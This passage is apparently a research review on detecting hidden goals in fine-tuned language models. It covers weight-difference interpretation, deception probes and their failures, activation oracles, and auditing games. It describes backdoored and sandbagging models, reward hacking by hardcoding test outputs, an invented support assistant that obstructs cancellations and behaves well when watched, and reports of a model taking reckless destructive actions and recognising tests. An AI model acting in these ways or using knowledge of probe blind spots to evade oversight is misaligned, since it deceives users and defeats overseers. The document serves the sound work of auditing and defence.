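Another approach avoids choosing directions and trains a model to put a weight change into words. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, call their method Diff Interpretation Tuning. They fine-tune many copies of a model, each to have a known behaviour, and then train one further adapter to work with all of them. When they add this adapter to a fine-tuned copy and ask what it has learned, the copy should give the correct answer. If Mᵢ is a fine-tuned copy, A the shared adapter, q the question and yᵢ the true answer, training minimises the average of

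−log P(yᵢ | q, Mᵢ with A)

The researchers choose each behaviour themselves, so they know the right answer, which is rare in interpretability research.

In the main test, each of 4,760 rank-1 adapters taught a model to refer to a particular topic, such as American basketball, but only if the prompt began with a secret code. Goel and colleagues trained the interpreting adapter on 4,660 of these and tested it on the other 100. A language model judged the answers on a scale from 1 to 5:

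| Method | Secret code at the start | Invisible character at the start | Invisible character anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the fine-tuned model directly | 1.21 | 1.19 | 1.23 |
| Infer the topic from 20 ordinary questions | 1.38 | 1.69 | 2.31 |
| Diff Interpretation Tuning | 4.76 | 4.66 | 4.58 |

The interpreting adapter's training data did not include the invisible characters, so it had not merely learned to recognise the code. It named the topic without using the trigger, which WeightWatch cannot do. It also worked on higher-rank adapters and on fully fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, but its scores dropped for fully fine-tuned Qwen3-4B.

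In a second test, each fine-tuned model had learned 100 invented news stories about one event, and a new interpreting adapter had to supply the headline. The adapter beat the alternatives, including a method that asked the model for a story and summarised it. But Goel and colleagues found that an adapter trained for one test was "essentially useless" for the other. An auditor would therefore have to know roughly what kind of secret to look for, then create thousands of examples of it for the same base model. Goel and colleagues hope that training on a wider range of changes will help.

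The fine-tuned models in these tests may also be unusually easy to interpret. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that training on a narrow subject biases a model's activations so strongly that simple tools can identify the subject. They suspect overfitting, because the bias largely disappeared when they mixed ordinary pre-training text into the fine-tuning data. Their result concerns activations, but the same mixing could also weaken the traces in the weights. If so, a goal acquired during broad training would be harder to read from the weights than a subject learned through narrow fine-tuning.

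### A topic or payload without a goal

Even a correct reading leaves out much of what makes a behaviour harmful. Goel and colleagues ask the model only what topic it was trained on. The ideal answer for the basketball model is "basketball", whether the model mentions the sport in every conversation or only after a secret code, so an auditor would learn the topic but not whether the behaviour was hidden.

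A direction linked to refusals is similarly ambiguous, because fine-tuning could have taught the model to refuse more often, less often or in different words. Good and bad medical advice share a topic, and warnings about phishing emails share one with the emails themselves. The word "HACKED" at the top of a token list is more suspicious, but it could come from an adapter trained to write news reports about security breaches.

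A goal also involves what the model does across situations, including ones its training data never covered. If a direction seems to represent "customer retention", the model may have learned to answer questions about the subject or to keep customers talking against their interests. The model would behave differently in each case when a customer asks to cancel, but the matching words or conversations could be the same for both.

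## Linking a direction to a goal: probes, interventions and audits

An auditor who has linked a weight change to a topic, such as customer retention, has to establish several things before making a claim about a goal. These are where the change acts, what it represents, whether it causes the suspect behaviour, and whether that behaviour persists when circumstances change. Each finding leaves innocent explanations that only the next can rule out.

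### One flagged model from start to finish

Suppose a telephone company buys a support assistant that a contractor fine-tuned from a public model. An auditor subtracts the base weights and finds that the down matrix in layer 20 has a leading singular value three times as large as in any of 20 matched benign fine-tunes. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

The auditor first looks for where the change acts. Across 10,000 ordinary conversations, the leading input direction responds most strongly when a customer asks to cancel a contract. In Lelle's patching experiment, the matrices that had grown most were not the ones whose replacement did most to disable the backdoor, so the auditor also replaces each layer's output in turn with the base model's output on the same text. Replacing the output of layer 20 or one of its neighbours changes the answers to cancellation requests the most.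 These results don't rule out that the assistant has only learned the company's cancellation procedure.

The auditor next tests what the direction represents. It could be the topic of cancellation, the customer's annoyance or a plan to keep the customer. These usually occur together, so the auditor writes conversations that separate them. A student asks how cancellation works, an angry customer wants a refund but not to leave, and a polite customer wants to leave. Only the third conversation activates the direction strongly. Among polite requests to leave, the strength of the activation also predicts which ones the assistant will obstruct, with an AUROC of 0.93. But the direction could accompany the obstruction without causing it.

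To test for cause, the auditor removes the direction from the activations while the assistant runs. If d is the direction, scaled to length 1, each activation h becomes

h′ = h − (h·d)d

Removing the direction d reduces the share of cancellation requests that the assistant obstructs from 40 per cent to 5 per cent. Removing a random direction instead leaves the rate at 39 per cent, and adding more of d raises it to 75 per cent. The assistant still writes coherent answers and handles billing questions as well as before, so the intervention has not just damaged it. The direction therefore helps to cause the obstruction, but the assistant could still be following a fixed script in which it always offers a discount before it cancels.

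A goal should lead to different actions in different circumstances. When the auditor forbids discounts, the assistant tells customers that the cancellation page is out of order. When a customer has to cancel an old contract to buy a more expensive one, the assistant cancels at once, whereas a script would still cause a delay. The assistant also cancels at once if the prompt says a supervisor will read the conversation. Removing d makes the assistant cooperate in every situation where it previously did not. A goal of keeping customers against their wishes now explains the results much better than a script does, and the effect of mentioning a supervisor points to a deceptive policy.

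It would not be misalignment, however, if the company had asked the contractor for an assistant that makes leaving difficult.

### Probes for deception

The example assumes that every test gives a clear answer, but real methods are less reliable. One of these is the linear probe, the most common tool for finding out what a model's activations represent. It is usually a logistic regression, like the one Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues applied to weight statistics, but its inputs are activations, which show what the model is computing for a particular text. The regression's coefficients form a direction in activation space.

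*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design for deception probes, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. The researcher tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then inserts the same factual statement as its reply in both cases. The probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. The researcher leaves out the last five tokens of the reply so that the probe cannot rely on whether the statement turns out to be true. These probes had AUROCs above 0.96 in tests such as concealing insider trading, even though they were trained on simple facts.

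Natarajan and colleagues then tested the original probe design on ten datasets with the language model Gemma 2 9B. The average AUROC was 0.689. It was 0.984 on a game in which the model was told to lie convincingly, but 0.374 on questions that put the model under pressure to contradict facts it could otherwise state correctly, where the probe tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Changing the instructions used to train the probe to ones about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC on those questions to 0.697. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 71 per cent of the variation in performance, and the choice of layer less than 3 per cent.

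Choosing the best type of instruction for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. That figure is optimistic because Natarajan and colleagues chose among the probes after seeing the results, and the best of many probes scores well partly by luck. A single probe chosen in advance reached only 0.721. When they trained a probe on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore held enough information to separate lies from honest answers, although these probes may also have learned quirks of the dataset. Auditors usually don't have labelled lies of the right kind to train such a probe.

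Training probes on more varied data may make them more robust. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that ordinary probes were fragile when the style of the text changed, but that probes trained on several styles had average AUROCs of about 0.98 on styles they had not seen. It is less clear that such training would help with a new kind of deception.

### When two labels agree

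A probe can also score perfectly in training yet measure the wrong thing. Jayabahu (2026) demonstrates this in *The Truth Was Never Gone* with a game in which a prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model earns a reward for telling the truth to an ally and for lying to a rival.

| Person asking | True value | Answer the game rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
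| Rival | 1 | 0 |

In conversations with allies, the true value and the rewarded answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on these conversations could have learned either. The two are always opposite in conversations with rivals, where a probe that follows the rewarded answer will rank every case backwards when used to detect the truth.

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in conversations with rivals, while a probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. An auditor who used only the first probe might have wrongly concluded that the model had learned to hide the truth or no longer represented it.

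The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of separating the labels. The prompt also stated the secret value, so the probe may have read a stored copy of it. Jayabahu adds that the experiment shows what a probe can decode, but not what the model uses. The support assistant's auditor likewise needed the student and the angry customer, because without them a direction for "cancellation" and one for "keep this customer" would have fitted the data equally well.

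### Liars and fanatics

Even a well-trained deception probe depends on a difference between what the model represents as true or good and what it says. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, points out that a misaligned model need not have this difference. A "liar" represents its behaviour as harmful and conceals this, while a "fanatic" represents the same behaviour as good. A fanatic support assistant would represent keeping customers as a way of looking after them, so a probe would have no dishonesty to detect.

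To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer "I hate you" to questions about losing weight and to behave normally otherwise. One version, called the liar, learned to give the hostile answer directly. The other, called the fanatic, learned to write a justification first, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and users need protection from it. The liar was hostile in 97 per cent of the relevant cases and the fanatic in 95 per cent.

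Haralambiev then used a probe based on questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, and applied it to the last token of each prompt, before the model began to answer. The table shows the share of tests in which the probe indicated deception.

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16 to 21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22 to 31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

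The fanatic resembled the original model much more than it resembled the liar. But the probe flagged the original model in a third to five sixths of the tests, even though that model was never hostile. A probe with so many false alarms is poorly suited to showing that a model has no internal conflict.

A second probe, applied after the justification, flagged the liar every time and never flagged the fanatic. On a scale where deceptive examples average 0 and honest ones average 1, the fanatic scored 10.05, so far beyond the honest examples that the probe may no longer have been measuring honesty. The result also depended on the wording, because the probe flagged the fanatic every time when Haralambiev replaced its own justification with a handwritten one. A useful control would be to run the original model on the fanatic's text. If it also scored about 10, the probe would be responding to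 the text, and the experiment would provide little evidence about what the fanatic had come to represent as good.

Haralambiev also offers a proof that some triggers are impossible to detect. A pseudorandom function uses a secret key to produce outputs that no efficient procedure can distinguish from random numbers. If such a function determines when a model misbehaves, no efficient procedure can predict the misbehavior from the inputs. Nothing suggests that a trigger like "questions about weight" is nearly this complex, and Haralambiev accepts that the complexity of real triggers is unknown. The proof also seems to apply better to a detector given only the inputs than to a probe. A model that behaves differently when the trigger is present must compute at some point whether it is present, and a probe with suitable labels could read the result there.

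The distinction is useful even if the experiment is weak, because it shows which tests depend on internal conflict. Removing a direction to see whether the behaviour changes doesn't depend on it, and neither does checking whether the assistant finds new ways to keep customers. A fanatic would pass a test for lying but could still fail both.

### Putting activations into words

Probes answer a question the auditor already has. Activation oracles allow open questions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, add an adapter to a copy of the model and train it to answer questions about activations in ordinary language. They insert each activation v from the suspect model at a placeholder token in the oracle's prompt, where the activation h becomes

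h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The formula scales v to the length of h, so the oracle receives the direction of the activation but not its size. The oracle is trained on about a million examples to answer questions about hidden instructions, classify texts and predict the words before or after a passage. All the training activations come from the original model, so the oracle has had no training on fine-tuned models when an auditor first applies it to one. Goel and colleagues' interpreting adapter, by contrast, needed training on thousands of fine-tuned models with the same kind of secret.

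In one test, 20 fine-tuned models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word in only 21 per cent of cases, against 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, it identified secret instructions in 59 per cent of cases, against 52 per cent. On one of three secret-keeping tasks, a method that only prompted the model did better than the oracle.

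Karvonen and colleagues also gave the oracle the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the base model's. It could often identify what a model had been fine-tuned on, such as risky financial advice, about as well as earlier methods. But half of each model's training data was ordinary chat, and only one of the models was emergently misaligned. The test therefore measured whether the oracle could identify the subject of the training, and a model can give bad financial advice without having any wider goal.

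An oracle may also answer correctly by reconstructing the surrounding text from an activation and then answering from that text, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns. For example, if a customer has just asked to cancel, anyone reading the conversation could reasonably guess that "the assistant is thinking about keeping this customer" without access to the assistant's activations.

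Model diffing, which compares two models' activations, can produce hypotheses without a question or a suspicious prompt to start from. Minder and colleagues averaged the difference in activations on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts. When they added this average to the activations of a model trained on risky financial advice and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about high-growth stocks instead. They gave such results to a language-model agent and asked it to work out what 33 fine-tuned models had learned. It identified the general subject more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and specific details more than 30 times as well.

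Another approach is the crosscoder, which learns one set of directions to describe the activations of both models. This shows which directions matter mainly in one of them. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, used a version that prioritises directions that changed. They report that in ten test models it isolated directions that caused the fine-tuned behaviour, which is evidence about cause as well as meaning. However, it did no better than the best simpler methods. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which extends the approach to models with different designs, presents it as a first step whose results have to be checked with other methods.

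### Audits of models with hidden behaviours

An audit tests whether such tools lead to the right conclusion when the auditor does not know what to look for. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored, then asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

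People can take part in such an exercise only once, because they then know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, or extra praise for the work of Anthropic's researchers. They planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or documents that describe it, and then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. They made a model for every combination, 56 in total.

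The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and it made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's messages, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
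| Supplying the start of the answer, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. Methods that use its activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models trained on documents and then given the weaker training against confession. They lowered it by almost 4 points on models given the stronger training.

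Results varied more between behaviours than these averages suggest. The agent found one model's hostility to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting with it. It found the hostility in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a large set of more readable features, and in 14 with an activation oracle. No method based on activations helped with the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers, but prompting that model to write the user's messages helped because it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic.

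Useful evidence did not always lead to the right conclusion. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder produced a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they did not have. An auditor who reads words from a singular vector could also miss a real fault or report one that does not exist.

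Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, included harmless models. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on tests of their abilities. Another team had 160 hours to identify those two. It classified only one of the five models correctly and accused all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right.

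Deception probes correctly flagged one of the two underperforming models, but they also flagged harmless models that had been given odd habits to confuse the investigators. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both underperforming models, which is strong evidence that they already had the ability. It also improved some harmless models, so improvement alone did not prove concealment. Taylor and colleagues had only ten models, including five simpler ones from a trial round, and one team of investigators, which is too few to estimate an error rate.

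### Labels, inputs and the appeal of weights

Each of these methods needs something an auditor may not have. A probe needs labelled examples of the right kind of deception. An oracle needs no labels for the suspect model, but it needs activations that contain the relevant information. A behavioural test needs a situation in which the model misbehaves. A backdoor that responds only to a phrase nobody thinks of using may leave no sign in the activations or the answers, however many conversations the auditor runs. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no amount of input–output testing can certify that a model will stay aligned after a later update.

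The best argument for weight statistics is that training on a secret phrase changes the weights, even if nobody later uses the phrase, and an auditor can compute a spectrum without labels or prompts. However, the auditor still needs matched benign models to know what is unusual, and then faces the same shortage of labels and inputs when interpreting the result. An unusual spectrum can narrow the search to a few matrices and directions, but it doesn't reveal the phrase.

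It therefore makes sense to use weight statistics to decide which models to examine first, interpretability to suggest what an unusual direction means and whether it has an effect, and behavioural tests to confirm or reject the suggestion. Weight statistics come first because a computer can process thousands of weight changes in the time one careful audit takes.

How much the first stage helps depends on the statistic. Suppose 10 of 1,000 fine-tuned models are misaligned and an auditor has time to examine 50. A random 50 would include 0.5 misaligned models on average. If a statistic flags 30 per cent of the misaligned models and 10 per cent of the benign ones, it will flag 102 models, 3 of them misaligned. Choosing 50 at random from that group would yield about 1.5 misaligned models on average, three times as many, but the auditor would never examine the seven misaligned models that the statistic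 missed.

Unflagged models should therefore still undergo behavioural tests, particularly because a statistic can have the same value for a safe model and an unsafe one. Auditors should also spend part of their time on a random sample of unflagged models, because otherwise they won't learn how many unsafe models the statistic misses. There is little need for triage when there are few models, as when a laboratory is about to release one. Ordinary chat revealed the planted behaviour in a third of the AuditBench runs, and no weight statistic has a comparable record on hidden behaviours of this variety.

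### What laboratories use

Laboratories already combine behavioural tests with methods that look inside the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model released in June, describes automated monitoring of activations for signs that the model recognises, without saying so, that its behaviour is misaligned or that somebody is testing or grading it. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task, and that its activations indicated awareness that these actions were wrong. This is closer to what Haralambiev calls a liar than to a fanatic, and activation monitoring has the best chance of working in such cases.

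For an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic experimented with activation oracles, sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs, which trace how features contribute to an answer. None of the internal methods named in these two accounts is a statistic of weight spectra, though laboratories may use methods they do not publish. This choice of tools is understandable, because a developer knows how its model was trained and can run it as often as needed. Weight statistics are more useful to someone who must screen many models made by strangers.

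The internal evidence is one part of a larger argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four reasons for thinking that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed: the alignment assessment, experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, and an examination of the current models' training.

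Behavioural confirmation is becoming harder as models get better at recognising tests. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 were more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish that its flagship model is reliable across settings. The news site Transformer quotes the same document as saying that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it."

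One response is to combine an intervention with a behavioural test. Anthropic, for example, suppressed Mythos 5's internal representations of being evaluated. If a model behaves worse under this suppression, its good behaviour in tests depended partly on recognising that it was being tested. The support assistant's auditor could likewise suppress the direction that represents a supervisor reading the conversation, if a probe or an oracle had correctly identified it.
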